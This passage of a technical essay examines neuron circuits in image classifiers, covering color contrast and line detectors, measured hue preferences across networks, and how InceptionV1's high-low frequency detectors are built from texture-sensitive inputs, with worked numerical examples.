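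Such a product ignores the max(0, …) steps, so it can mislead when separate paths cancel. The paths to unit 208 add up, because color in the center inhibits it whatever the intermediate unit's orientation. Cancellation is a problem when color contrast units feed line detectors.

### Color changes across a line

Line detectors first appear in conv2d2 and respond to longer lines than first-layer Gabor filters do. Color contrast units help them respond when the two sides of a line differ in color. Olah and colleagues show a vertical line detector and a nearly horizontal one. In both, a color change across the line excites the detector regardless of the hues, and a color change along the line inhibits it.

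If φ is the orientation of the line, the weight from contrast unit (h, θ) depends only on θ − φ, not on the hue h. The weight is positive when θ − φ is 90° or 270° and negative when it is 0° or 180°. This circuit keeps orientation and discards hue, the reverse of the green-purple circuit.

It also discards which side has which color, and the identity explains why it must. If the weight is the same for every hue, then

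W(h, θ) = W(h + 180°, θ) = W(h, θ + 180°).

A unit that responds equally to all hues can't distinguish a color contrast from the same contrast turned by 180°. This suits it to detecting lines, which also look the same after half a turn.

A line detector needs several contrast units as inputs because one weighted sum can't detect borders between every pair of colors. If green on the left and purple on the right raises the sum, swapping them lowers it. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Le and Kayal, 2020) demonstrated this with patches of 5 × 5 pixels, half with a diagonal edge between two random colors and half with random noise. A single linear unit distinguished them with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. Adding a hidden layer with three filters raised the accuracy to 99.9%.

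Adding up contrast units with different preferred hues makes the total less sensitive to hue, as an idealized case shows. Suppose all the units have the same orientation, and a unit with preferred hue h_k responds to a border of hue h with max(0, cos(h − h_k)). Two units with opposite preferred hues add up to 1 when the border matches either of them, but to 0 when its hue is 90° away from both. With three units 120° apart, the total stays between 0.87 and 1 for every hue. Adding three more units midway between them doubles the total but leaves the relative variation the same. So even if the units are identical except for preferred hue, the response of a line detector that adds up six hues still varies by about 13% with hue.

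Le and Kayal tested units in a trained VGG-16, another image classifier, on edges of random colors against noise, using the threshold that gave each unit its highest accuracy. The best units in the second layer reached only about 60 to 63%, although that layer could in principle do the task. In the third layer, the best reached between 87% and 98%, depending on the edge's orientation. But only 18% of the units tested reached 75% for any orientation, so most did not detect edges reliably across colors.

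Olah and colleagues give no comparable measurement for InceptionV1. Their two line detectors show the expected signs for contrast units of many hues, but a detector could receive excitation from every hue and still respond much more to blue against yellow than to red against cyan. One could measure this by drawing the same line between pairs of opposite hues of equal brightness and plotting the detector's activation around the color wheel.

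Multiplying the weights back to the pixels can hide the effect of color on a line detector. A green-purple contrast unit has weights vs, and its opposite has −vs. If both excite the line detector equally, their contributions sum to vs − vs = 0. *Visualizing Weights* describes the same cancellation for boundary detectors, which respond to changes of texture in both directions. In the actual network, a border between green and purple activates one of the two contrast units and max(0, …) sets the other to zero, so the active unit still excites the line detector.

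## Measured hue preferences in other networks and their causes

In several other image classifiers, researchers have measured the hue preferences of single units instead of judging them from feature visualizations. Most of these networks have units for many hues but favor some parts of the color wheel. The favored parts depend on the training images, the network's design and, to some extent, how the researchers ran the test.

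### Opponent units and the effect of a narrow layer

Neuroscientists call a cell opponent if some stimuli raise its activity above its resting level and others lower it below. In 2019, Harris, Mihai and Hare applied this definition to image classifiers in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*. In their longer 2020 study, Harris and colleagues trained 2,490 networks in nine settings.

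Each network starts with two convolutional layers that represent the retina, followed by up to four "ventral" layers, named after the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. Every convolutional layer has 32 units except the second, which has between 1 and 32. In the main experiment, the networks learned to classify photographs from CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide and fall into ten categories.

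A unit's baseline is its response to a black image. The unit is color opponent if some uniformly colored images raise its response above the baseline and others lower it below. It is spatially opponent if the same is true of gray striped images that vary in orientation, frequency and phase. A unit that is opponent in both tests is double opponent. A unit is non-opponent if its responses go only above or only below the baseline, and unresponsive if they always equal it.

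When the second layer had only one unit, that unit was color opponent in nearly every network. In wider second layers, up to half of the units were not color opponent. Narrowing the second layer made color opponency less common in the third layer, but it returned in the fourth. Spatial opponency followed much the same pattern, and most color opponent units were also spatially opponent. Networks with untrained random weights had no opponent units of either kind, so training must create them.

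These proportions are hard to compare with InceptionV1's families. Double-opponent cells in the brain respond mainly to patterns of color, but Flachot (2022) points out in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* that the tests by Harris and colleagues contained no color contrast. An ideal color contrast unit would fail both tests and count as unresponsive. If its weights are again a product v(c)·s(p), with v and s each summing to zero, a uniform color gives zero because s cancels, and gray stripes give zero because v cancels. A unit that adds a gray edge filter to a uniform preference for red over cyan would count as double opponent, although it never compares the colors of two places.

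### Which hues units prefer at each depth

Harris and colleagues initially described the most common opponent pair in the second layer as red and green. In the larger study, they checked which hue excited each unit most, given the hue that inhibited it most, and found that the main axis was green-magenta. Most opponent units in narrow layers preferred one of the six hues in which every color channel is either off or at full strength: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta.

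The test images bias the measured peaks toward these six hues. At full saturation, the color wheel runs along the edges of the cube of possible red, green and blue values, and the six hues are corners of that cube. The response of a unit that computes a weighted sum changes at a constant rate along each edge, so its maximum is always at a corner. For example, a unit with weights of 1 for red, 0.3 for green and −1.3 for blue gives 1 for red, 1.15 for orange and 1.3 for yellow. It therefore counts as a yellow unit, although a gray tinted slightly in the direction of its weights is orange, with a hue of about 42°. The same six peaks appeared in the untrained networks.

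The test therefore can't show whether such units cover the wheel evenly. It can identify units that are not simple weighted sums, because only those units can respond most to a hue between two corners. Harris and colleagues found some of them in the wider second layers, with peaks at orange-red and at a blue near cyan.

*Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018), the first study in Flachot's thesis, instead measures hue along axes from a principal component analysis of the training pixels, which finds uncorrelated directions of color variation. Across 35 trained copies of AlexNet, about half of the first-layer units responded mainly to color and half mainly to brightness. The color units clustered around two axes at right angles, but the clusters were broad and visible only when Flachot pooled all 35 networks. In any one network, the color units preferred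 a wide range of hues.

*Color for object recognition* (Flachot and Gegenfurtner, 2021) used photographs to measure hue preferences in deeper layers. For each unit in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, Flachot and Gegenfurtner found the patch from 1.2 million training images that activated it most. They divided the patch into regions of similar color and changed the color of one region at a time, leaving the shapes intact. In the first VGG layers, most color units preferred a single hue across their whole receptive field. By the fourth layer, most color units preferred different hues in different regions. Flachot and Gegenfurtner call such units double opponent. AlexNet had them in its first layer. In both AlexNet and the VGG networks, double-opponent units appeared once receptive fields were about 10 pixels wide.

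The preferred hues varied widely in early layers and gradually narrowed to a blue-orange axis in late ones. Flachot notes that the order is nearly the opposite in the macaque visual system. Cells in the thalamus, an early stage, prefer hues along two axes, whereas cells in later cortical areas prefer a much wider range.

Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, also found that hue preferences widen, from a few opponent axes in the early stages of their network to a wide sampling of hues beyond the first layer. This seems to conflict with the narrowing that Flachot and Gegenfurtner found, but depth may partly explain the difference, because preferences could spread out over the first few layers and narrow later. Harris and colleagues, whose networks have at most six convolutional layers, also found a wider range of preferred hues just after the narrow layer. The blue-orange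 axis is clearest in the last layers of networks with up to 16 convolutional layers.

The measured share of color-selective units also depends on the method. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) averaged the 100 image crops that activated each unit most and measured how far the average's main color variation departed from gray. By this measure, 40% of the units in the first layer of VGG-M were color selective, 30% in the second and about 20% in deeper layers. But a unit that detected the shape of a lemon and ignored its color would still produce a yellow average. Engilberge and colleagues found that less than 15% of the units in every layer of their networks were color selective. Flachot suspects the share was low because their photographs showed things like planes and sheep, which color does little to identify.

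The choice of color wheel can also affect whether a set of hue preferences is evenly spaced or clustered. Flachot's hue angles depend on how one scales the two color axes, and stretching one axis moves some hues closer together and others farther apart.

More recent work tends to test whole networks. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) covers 50 pretrained models, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids. This range helps in comparing training methods, but a whole model's color thresholds don't show which hues its units prefer.

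### The colors of natural images

Opponent filters also emerge without a classification task. Harris and colleagues review earlier work in which independent component analysis of small color patches from photographs produced edge filters that contrast light with dark, yellow with blue, and red with green. These filters resemble the units in InceptionV1's first layer.

In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) examine why some hues might stand out. They converted more than 225 million pixels from 503 calibrated photographs into simulated responses of the eye's three cone types. Principal component analysis gave one brightness axis and two color axes, which they rescaled to equal variance.

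After this step, the aim of making signals uncorrelated can't favor any particular hue. The rescaled colors x have the identity matrix I as their covariance. For any rotation R, the rotated colors Rx have covariance

R I Rᵀ = I,

so every rotated set of axes is equally uncorrelated. But the colors still differ in how often they reach extremes. Very saturated colors are more common than a normal distribution with the same variance would predict, especially in certain directions such as red.

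Belsten and colleagues used sparse coding to capture these differences. Their model approximates each color x as a sum of a few fixed directions a_i, with nonnegative amounts s_i, by minimizing

½‖x − Σ s_i a_i‖² + λ Σ s_i.

The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes large total amounts, with λ setting the balance. With six directions, the model learned red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. Rotating the four hues together around the color wheel increased the combined penalty. With four directions, the model learned only two strong hues, red and yellow-green, and with eight it added violet.

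The favored hues therefore depend on both the images and the number of available directions. The model also treats every pixel separately, so it can't predict center-surround or color contrast layouts. The model gives a reason to expect uneven hue preferences, but a classifier with hundreds of units won't necessarily have the same four preferred hues.

Experiments with altered colors show more directly that training images affect hue preferences. Harris and colleagues trained networks on images whose hues they had shifted by 90°. The peak at orange-red moved by exactly 90°, to green. The peaks at the corners of the color cube moved only to nearby corners, because an exact shift would have put the green peak at 210°, halfway between cyan and blue. The orange-red preference therefore depends on the training images, while the corner preferences also depend on how the input encodes color. Networks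 trained on images in CIELAB, a color space with separate channels for lightness, green-red and blue-yellow, again had units that preferred orange-red or cyan-blue.

In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment on whole layers, measuring how much each layer's activations changed when the hue of a uniform image changed slightly. In ResNet18, another classifier, this sensitivity followed how often each hue appears in ImageNet. When they retrained the network on images with hues shifted by 90°, the sensitivity shifted accordingly.

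One proposed explanation for uneven sensitivity uses a simpler network that learns to reproduce its input x as Wx. The perfect solution is W = I, which treats all directions equally. But gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, learns each principal component at a rate proportional to its standard deviation. If training stops before W reaches I, the network remains more sensitive to the directions in which the images vary most. Uneven sensitivity can therefore arise even when a network has enough units to represent its whole input.

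A layer's sensitivity to a hue is different from the number of units that prefer it. A tuning curve is flat at its peak and steepest on its sides, so a small change from a unit's preferred hue has little effect on its response. Harris and colleagues found dips in sensitivity at hues that many units preferred. Benjamin and colleagues' results support an influence of image colors, but they don't give the distribution of preferred hues.

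The late blue-orange axis plausibly comes from the images too. *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* finds that the colors of objects in several image databases are overwhelmingly orangish. Rafegas and colleagues found that the color preferences of units in VGG-M matched ImageNet's color biases.

### The task and the architecture

Color helps with classifying ImageNet photographs. When Rafegas and colleagues removed it, VGG-M's error rate for its top answer rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. Networks might develop fewer color-opponent units when color matters less to their task, and Harris and colleagues did find less color opponency in networks that read house numbers. However, those networks were trained on different images as well as a different task. Training networks on the same images with different labels would isolate the effect of the task.

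Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the red, green and blue channels of the images were randomly reordered. Most color opponency disappeared, but spatial opponency remained. Reordering the channels removes any reason to favor one hue over another but doesn't remove color, since the differences between channels are as large as before. A network that only needed to represent its images efficiently would still have a use for units that compare channels. Color no longer helped to identify the object, so the near disappearance of these units suggests that classification also matters.

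The narrow layer shows that architecture also has an effect. Harris and colleagues suspect that a network with few units at one stage must encode color more efficiently there. But on ImageNet the effect appeared only with the narrowest layers, and those networks reached only 5% to 20% accuracy. InceptionV1's first two layers have 64 units each, twice as many as the widest second layer they tested, so their results do little to explain why it has so many color units.

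Architecture can also influence where color units form without changing their hues. In 32 of Flachot's 35 copies of AlexNet, color and black and white were separated between the network's two halves more than expected by chance. The copies' accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point, so the separation can't matter much for performance.

### Several hues without equivariance

A layer can contain the same detector in several hues and still not be equivariant to an arbitrary hue shift. Suppose four units share the tuning curve max(0, cos(h − h_i)) and have preferred hues of 0°, 60°, 180° and 240°. A red spot at 0° gives

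(1, 0.5, 0, 0).

Shifting the hue by 180° gives (0, 0, 1, 0.5), the same numbers in a new order, but shifting it by 90° gives (0, 0.87, 0, 0), which is not a reordering of the original numbers. If the preferred hues were evenly spaced at 90°, a 90° shift would only reorder the numbers, but a 45° shift would still change (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). With a finite number of units, reordering can match only certain hue shifts, and with uneven spacing it matches fewer or none.

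Clustering on two axes need not lose information, though. For the evenly spaced units at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, subtracting the activations of opposite units gives cos h and sin h. After a hue shift of δ, the first difference becomes

cos(h + δ) = cos δ · cos h − sin δ · sin h,

and the second changes in a similar way. The shift mixes the old values with weights that depend only on δ. This is equivariance in a broader sense than reordering, and it works for every angle. A later layer could combine these four units to respond to any hue.

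It requires the tuning curves to have this cosine shape and the same height. A first-layer unit that compares color channels meets the first condition, because its response to a hue rotation about the axis of grays is a cosine before max(0, …) is applied. Units that respond only to a narrow range of hues don't meet it. In the sparse coding model of Belsten and colleagues, red and blue have broader tuning curves than green and yellow, so the four curves don't even have the same shape.

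Whole networks also treat hues unevenly. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports that such a network represents hue in categories, so a small shift across a category border can matter more than an equal shift within a category. In the three networks that Flachot and Gegenfurtner studied, hue shifts of about 90° reduced classification accuracy the most, making it lower than for gray versions of the same images. Shifting hues to their opposites reduced accuracy less, perhaps because units with a second preferred hue in the same region usually preferred the opposite of the first.

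## What high-low frequency detectors respond to

A high-low frequency detector responds to a fine pattern on one side of its receptive field and a coarser pattern on the other. Like a color contrast unit, which responds to different hues on the two sides, it has a direction. Schubert and colleagues describe fifteen of these detectors, all in layer mixed3a.

### An unexpected family

Researchers found these units while examining InceptionV1's early layers one unit at a time, with no such detector in mind. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave an early description in *Zoom In* and admitted that the units had confused them at first. Curve detectors had been much easier to anticipate because neuroscientists already knew of them in the visual cortex of animals, a network can build them from edge detectors, and their possible uses in later layers are easy to guess.

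In hindsight, high-low frequency detectors have a plausible use too. A camera focuses at one distance, so a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background. The object's outline is then where fine texture gives way to blur. Olah and colleagues think the units provide one of several cues the network uses to find these outlines.

Researchers who explain a network unit by unit might succeed only with patterns they could have guessed beforehand. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues raise this worry and offer these detectors as a counterexample, since they were a surprise. The counterexample is modest, because fifteen units with a simple explanation don't show how many other units lack one.

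### Generated pictures

Schubert and colleagues generated images to activate these units as strongly as possible. Each image was textured on one side and smooth on the other, and the direction of this contrast differed from unit to unit. For unit 136, they also generated a deliberately varied set of images, all of which had the same contrast between high and low frequencies. The unit is therefore unlikely to respond just as strongly to something unrelated, such as an eye or a colored spot.

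Other patterns appear along the boundary in these pictures, but Schubert and colleagues think they probably lie outside the region that has much effect on the unit. The fine texture is always green and magenta, and the pictures alone can't show whether a unit requires those colors or would respond without them.

In images generated to activate the unit, the smooth side is weaker evidence of what the unit responds to than the textured side. The methods that generate these images usually suppress high frequencies, because otherwise noise would dominate the image, so an area that had no effect on the unit could also come out smooth.

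### Photographs

The photographs that most strongly activate unit 136 contain the same contrast. In many of them, the fine side is an object in focus and the smooth side is a blurred background. Examples include the lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. But the background doesn't have to be blurred, because the unit also responds to an MP3 player where brushed metal meets a shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark.

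Photographs can't show whether high-low frequency detectors respond to frequency itself or to other properties that tend to accompany it. A microphone, for example, usually also differs from the wall behind it in color, brightness and contrast, and there is an edge between them.

The strongest examples also show little about weaker activations, which are far more common. For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata labeled more than 800 images sampled from every activation level of one curve detector in mixed3b, without seeing how strongly each image activated the unit. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's expected activation across the dataset. Many of the remaining images contained subtle curves that Cammarata had missed.

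Schubert and colleagues report no such count for high-low frequency detectors, but a later project provides some indirect evidence. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) wanted photographs that clearly show a change of frequency, so they collected the ones that activate the mixed3a family most. They had to keep only the top 0.001%, roughly a dozen training images per unit, for the pattern to be clearly present. At lower activations, the units may be responding to imperfect versions of the pattern, as the curve detector mostly does, or to something else.

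### Drawn boundaries

Synthetic images avoid many of these problems. Schubert and colleagues filled one side of an image with a high-frequency pattern and the other with a low-frequency pattern, then rotated the image. They didn't know how different the two frequencies had to be, so they also varied the ratio between them. Plotting a unit's response against both rotation and frequency ratio shows whether its preferred direction stays the same when the ratio changes. Each unit clearly preferred a limited range of directions, and together the units covered the full 360°.

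These images contain no objects and no depth, so the units can't depend on either. Rotating the image turns the texture's stripes along with the boundary, but the stripes' angle alone can't explain the responses. A half turn leaves the stripes at the same angle and only moves them to the other side, so a unit that responded only to their angle would have two preferred ranges, 180° apart, instead of one.

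It is also unclear whether a unit responds to the ratio between the two frequencies or has a preferred frequency for each side of its field. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels next to stripes that repeat every 16 have a frequency ratio of 4 to 1, as do stripes that repeat every 8 pixels next to stripes that repeat every 32. Doubling an image's size turns the first pair into the second, which should make little difference to a unit that responds to the ratio but should change the response of one with preferred frequencies. Telling these apart would require varying the two frequencies independently. Schubert and colleagues also don't describe varying the contrast or brightness of the two sides.

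*Zoom In* lists seven tests for curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues thought all seven could work for high-low frequency detectors with some changes. Schubert and colleagues report five of them, including two based on the weights. They don't report rebuilding the detectors with weights set by hand, or rotating photographs to see whether one unit's response falls as the next unit's rises. Rotating photographs would be especially useful here, because real textures are much more varied than drawn ones. Olah and colleagues point out that even all seven tests together can't rule out a rare second pattern that also activates a unit.

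### Why the family needs the full circle

A simplified unit shows why reversing the boundary calls for a different detector. Suppose it subtracts the fineness of the texture on its left from the fineness on its right. A boundary with fineness 0.9 on the right and 0.1 on the left gives

0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

After a half turn, the same unit computes

0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8,

which max(0, …) changes to zero. Some other unit, one that subtracts right from left, has to respond instead. A line detector needs no such partner, because a line repeats after 180°.

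In the real network, a high-low frequency detector may also respond weakly to the reverse of its preferred boundary. Cammarata and colleagues found that curve detectors in the same layer, mixed3a, respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. They call these responses echoes, and the curve detectors in mixed3b don't have them. Schubert and colleagues don't mention echoes in high-low frequency detectors, but they give no number for how strongly a unit responds 180° away from its preferred direction.

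### Spacing, width and gaps

If the fifteen units were evenly spaced, 24° apart, none would have an exact opposite. A half turn is 7.5 steps, so a reversed boundary would fall midway between two units, 12° from each.

How much that matters depends on the width of the tuning curves. A unit 12° away from the boundary's direction still gives 98% of its maximum response if the response falls off as the cosine of the angle, but only 64% if the tuning curve is a bell shape that drops to half its height 15° from the peak. A family of narrowly tuned detectors could therefore respond quite differently to an image and to the same image rotated by 180°, even if they were all perfect copies.

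Even spacing is only an assumption, because Schubert and colleagues describe the tuning curves in general terms and don't give the preferred directions, the widths, or the sizes of any gaps. If fifteen ranges cover the whole circle, their widths must add up to at least 360°, so the average range is at least 24° wide. Some of the units could still share nearly the same direction while others are far apart.

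Even that limit assumes that the units literally cover every direction. Cammarata and colleagues also describe their curve detectors as spanning all orientations, although that family has gaps. They explain this partly by pointing to double curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to curves in two directions and help fill the gaps. The high-low family could have gaps too, whether or not other units fill them.

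Measuring the spacing would require small steps in angle. With steps of 10° or 20°, a tuning curve could look smooth even if the unit's response jumped up and down between the measured points. Cammarata and colleagues found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move a unit's activation by several standard deviations, and they saw similar fragility in other families of units, as early as the Gabor filters in the network's second layer. The images with different frequency ratios would help somewhat, since a jump that occurred at only one ratio would stand out.

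### Frequency changes inside an object

High-low frequency detectors often respond at the edges of objects, but they are not object boundary detectors. They also respond where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its screen, and to the text of a watermark, which isn't the outline of anything in the scene. A unit that responded only to changes in frequency would not respond to the outline of a smooth white cup in front of a smooth gray wall, because the texture doesn't change there. InceptionV1 has separate units for object boundaries in mixed3b, which combine changes in frequency with other cues such as edges and color contrast.

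Konz and colleagues tested a related distinction in another classifier, ResNet-18, which they trained on a tenth of ImageNet. They used probes, which are simple linear classifiers that detect a concept from the activations of one layer. The probes could separate the high-low photographs from random ones, but a probe might do this just by detecting boundaries. So they also trained probes to separate the high-low photographs from ones that strongly activate 57 boundary and curve detectors in a later layer of InceptionV1. These probes were about 75% to 90% accurate, depending on the layer of ResNet-18, compared with 50% for guessing.

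This supports treating the two kinds of unit as different, but the test was small. It used 20 photographs, so each one counts for 5 percentage points of a single probe's accuracy, although the published figures average over five trained networks. The two sets of photographs may also differ in more than frequency. Units in later layers depend on a larger part of the image, so the photographs that activate them most might show larger or more complete objects, and a probe could use that difference rather than frequency.

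### Larger versions in mixed4a

The researchers who sorted InceptionV1's units by hand also noticed larger high-low frequency detectors in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b. They list units 245, 93, 392 and 301. A mixed3a unit with a 3×3 window depends on 43 pixels of the image's width, while a mixed4a unit can depend on up to 171, about three-quarters of the width. The four units therefore resemble the larger circle detectors that Olah and colleagues found in later layers.

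The larger detectors in mixed4a are true scaled copies of the mixed3a units only if they prefer coarser textures on both sides as well as a longer boundary. Enlarging an image would then move the response from the mixed3a units to the mixed4a units, as equivariance to scale requires. But the mixed4a units might instead respond to the same fine texture along a longer boundary, as they would if they added up the responses of several small detectors in a row. Enlarging the image would then coarsen the texture beyond what either layer prefers, and the response could fade in both.

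Drawing the same boundaries at several magnifications and recording both layers would settle this. Schubert and colleagues test only the mixed3a units, and the list of four doesn't include tuning curves, preferred directions or preferred frequencies. Four units would each need a range of 90° on average to cover the circle, so the family may well be incomplete at this size. Gorton suggests extending the method that compared rotated and reflected features to include changes of scale, which would be one way to look for matching detectors without choosing them by eye. But Gorton's experiment covers only mixed3b, and a search for these copies would have to compare mixed3a with mixed4a.

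## How high-low frequency detectors are built and used

A high-low frequency detector in mixed3a could get its orientation from its inputs or from how its weights arrange them. The layer below, conv2d2, might already have units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, whose responses the detector could pass on or refine. Curve detectors in mixed3b similarly refine simpler ones in mixed3a that already have an orientation. Alternatively, conv2d2 might only have units that respond to fine texture, or to smooth texture, at any orientation. The detector would then need positive weights from the fine-texture units on one side of its window and negative weights on the other.

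Schubert and colleagues examined the weights to decide between these possibilities. They found that the detectors are mostly built by arranging inputs that have no direction of their own.

### The same inputs for every direction

Most of the weights from conv2d2 to unit 110 of mixed3a are either positive on the left and negative on the right, or the reverse. The other high-low frequency detectors have similar patterns in other orientations.

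The units these weights come from provide stronger evidence. For every detector, the conv2d2 units with the largest weights fall into the same two groups, one that responds to fine textures in general and one that responds to coarse or smooth ones. If the detectors got their direction from their inputs, a detector for fine texture on the right would rely on different units from a detector for fine texture at the top. Directional inputs were available, since a few conv2d2 units respond to different textures on their two sides.

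Olah and colleagues think this is probably the simplest kind of equivariant circuit. Rotating the image changes which detector responds but leaves the inputs roughly unchanged, so the weights only have to rotate from one detector to the next.

Within each column of the window, the weights roughly follow the ratio 1-2-1, which reminded Schubert and colleagues of the Sobel filter. This standard edge filter in image processing subtracts the brightness on one side of a point from the brightness on the other and counts the middle row double.

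### Splitting the weights into two factors

People can see groups that aren't there, so Schubert and colleagues also looked for the two groups with one-sided non-negative matrix factorization. They applied it to the weights of six detectors. With a 3×3 window, each conv2d2 unit has nine weights to each detector and 54 weights to all six. Writing each unit's 54 weights as a column gives a table with 54 rows and 192 columns, which the method approximates as

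W(i, d, n) ≈ h(i) · s(d, n) + l(i) · t(d, n).

Here i is a conv2d2 unit, d is a position in the window, and n is one of the six detectors. The channel factors h and l each have one number per conv2d2 unit, which gives the unit's share in that factor's group. The spatial factors s and t give the positions where each group excites or inhibits each detector. The full table has 10,368 numbers, and the approximation needs only 492.

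The method is one-sided because h and l can't be negative but s and t can. If all four had to be non-negative, their products couldn't represent the inhibition that the detectors depend on.

A made-up table for a single detector shows why the channel factors have to be non-negative:

| Input unit | Weight on the left | Weight on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A, fine texture | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, fine texture | −0.6 | 0.6 |
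| C, smooth texture | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| D, smooth texture | 0.2 | −0.2 |

If the factors can have any sign, a single product reproduces the whole table, with channel factor (0.9, 0.6, −0.4, −0.2) and spatial factor (−1, 1). This channel factor mixes both kinds of unit and represents "fine minus smooth". If channel factors can't be negative, units A and C can't share a product, because their weights have opposite signs at each position. The table then needs two products, (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) with (−1, 1) and (0, 0, 0.4, 0.2) with (1, −1), and each channel factor represents a group of similar units.

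The restriction would split any inputs that act in opposite ways, so finding two factors is weak evidence by itself. The stronger evidence is that the same two channel factors serve all six detectors, and that one factor contains fine-texture units and the other smooth-texture units. Schubert and colleagues call them the HF-factor (high frequency) and the LF-factor (low frequency).

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, describe a method with the same sign restrictions and relate it to clustering. K-means, a common clustering method, assigns each column of a table to one group and represents the group by its average column. Their method lets a column belong to several groups by different amounts. It starts from the K-means groups and adds 0.2 to every membership. It then alternates between finding the best spatial factors for the current memberships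 and multiplying each membership by a positive number chosen so that the error can't increase. The memberships start out positive, so they never become negative.

In a small example by Ding and colleagues, the restriction raised the error only slightly, from 0.27940 for the best two products of any sign to 0.27944. But the groups overlapped, and one column had memberships of 0.77 and 1.03 in the two. A conv2d2 unit could likewise contribute to both the HF-factor and the LF-factor.

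The five largest contributions to the HF-factor are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55, and those to the LF-factor are 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.34. Relative sizes within each factor are meaningful, and the top LF units contribute more equally than the top HF units. The HF-factor's larger numbers don't mean that it has more influence, because doubling h and halving s leaves their product unchanged.

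Schubert and colleagues don't say how much of the variation in the weights these two factors explain. *Visualizing Weights* warns that units usually have a long tail of small weights, whose combined importance is unknown. The factors summarize the strongest connections well, but the detectors could also depend on many weaker ones that don't fit the pattern.

### Testing the factors on textures

A factor is a weighted combination of units, so researchers can generate an image that activates it or measure its response, as they can for a single unit. The image generated for the HF-factor shows a generic fine texture, and the image for the LF-factor shows a generic coarse texture. But these images can't rule out that a factor prefers some particular fine or coarse pattern.

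Schubert and colleagues therefore also drew textures that each had a single frequency and no boundary, and rotated them. Both factors responded mostly to frequency and very little to orientation. Averaged over all orientations, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. Some effect of orientation was unavoidable, because the textures consisted of cosine waves at right angles to each other and so looked different after most rotations.

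The waves in these textures repeated one to ten times across the image. If the images had the network's usual width of 224 pixels, even the finest waves were about 22 pixels long, wider than the 19-pixel-wide region that a conv2d2 unit depends on. Fur and printed text are much finer. The test would then show that the factors prefer different frequencies within a fairly coarse range, but it would not show where the HF-factor's response peaks.

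At positions where the HF-factor excites a detector, the LF-factor inhibits it by a similar amount, and vice versa. The detector therefore roughly compares the HF response minus the LF response on one side with the same difference on the other.

This helps with the question of whether a detector responds to the ratio between two frequencies or has a preferred frequency for each side. Let D(f) be the HF response minus the LF response to a texture of frequency f. A detector that subtracts one side from the other computes D(f₁) − D(f₂). If D rises in proportion to the logarithm of frequency, so that D(f) = k · log f plus a constant, then

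D(f₁) − D(f₂) = k · log(f₁/f₂),

and only the ratio matters, so enlarging the image leaves the response unchanged. But D can't keep rising forever, since a network can't respond to details finer than its pixels. Beyond the range where D rises steadily, enlarging or shrinking the image would change the response. The circuit therefore allows invariance to scale over a limited range at most. Finding that range would require fitting the factors' tuning curves, which Schubert and colleagues present without a fit.

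### How much comes from the network's design

The narrow 1×1 layer between conv2d2 and the 3×3 windows of mixed3a resembles the factorization in structure. Multiplying its weights by those of the 3×3 windows gives a sum of 96 products, each with one list of channel weights and one set of spatial patterns. Schubert and colleagues caution that this structure may partly explain why the two factors came out so clearly.

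But the narrow layer doesn't force this result. A table with 54 rows can always be reproduced exactly with at most 54 products, so a limit of 96 doesn't restrict the six detectors. The layer could still have an indirect effect if training leads many detectors to share a few of the 96 channels. Schubert and colleagues found similar factors in networks without such a layer, which is stronger evidence against the design being the main cause.

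Multiplying weights while ignoring the max(0, …) steps is a rougher approximation for conv2d1, two layers below the detectors, because it skips more of these steps. Suppose an intermediate unit computes max(0, p − q) from two lower units. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, the unit's activation is already zero and raising q has no effect, but under the approximation, raising q always lowers the activation. Schubert and colleagues interpret the multiplied weights as the influence a lower unit would have if the units in between were active.

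With that approximation, the factorization again gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor in conv2d1. Another analysis suggests the network starts to separate frequencies even earlier. *Branch Specialization* finds that, in the weights between InceptionV1's first two layers, frequency appears to be the second most important factor, after color, in determining which units connect. A small network whose first layer was split into four branches also developed separate branches for different frequencies. Two branches were mostly black and white, with high and middle frequencies, and the other two were for color, with middle and low frequencies.

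### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Take a 3×3 grid of positions, with a high-frequency and a low-frequency signal at each one, and an image with fine texture on the right. The detector's weights follow the Sobel pattern, with opposite signs for the two signals:

| Row | High-frequency signal | Low-frequency signal | Weights for high | Weights for low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
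| Top | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Middle | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | −2, 0, 2 | 2, 0, −2 |
| Bottom | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 |

The high-frequency signals contribute (1 + 2 + 1) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 3.2. The low-frequency signals contribute (1 + 2 + 1) × (0.8 − 0) = 3.2. With a constant b of zero, the detector's activation is 6.4.

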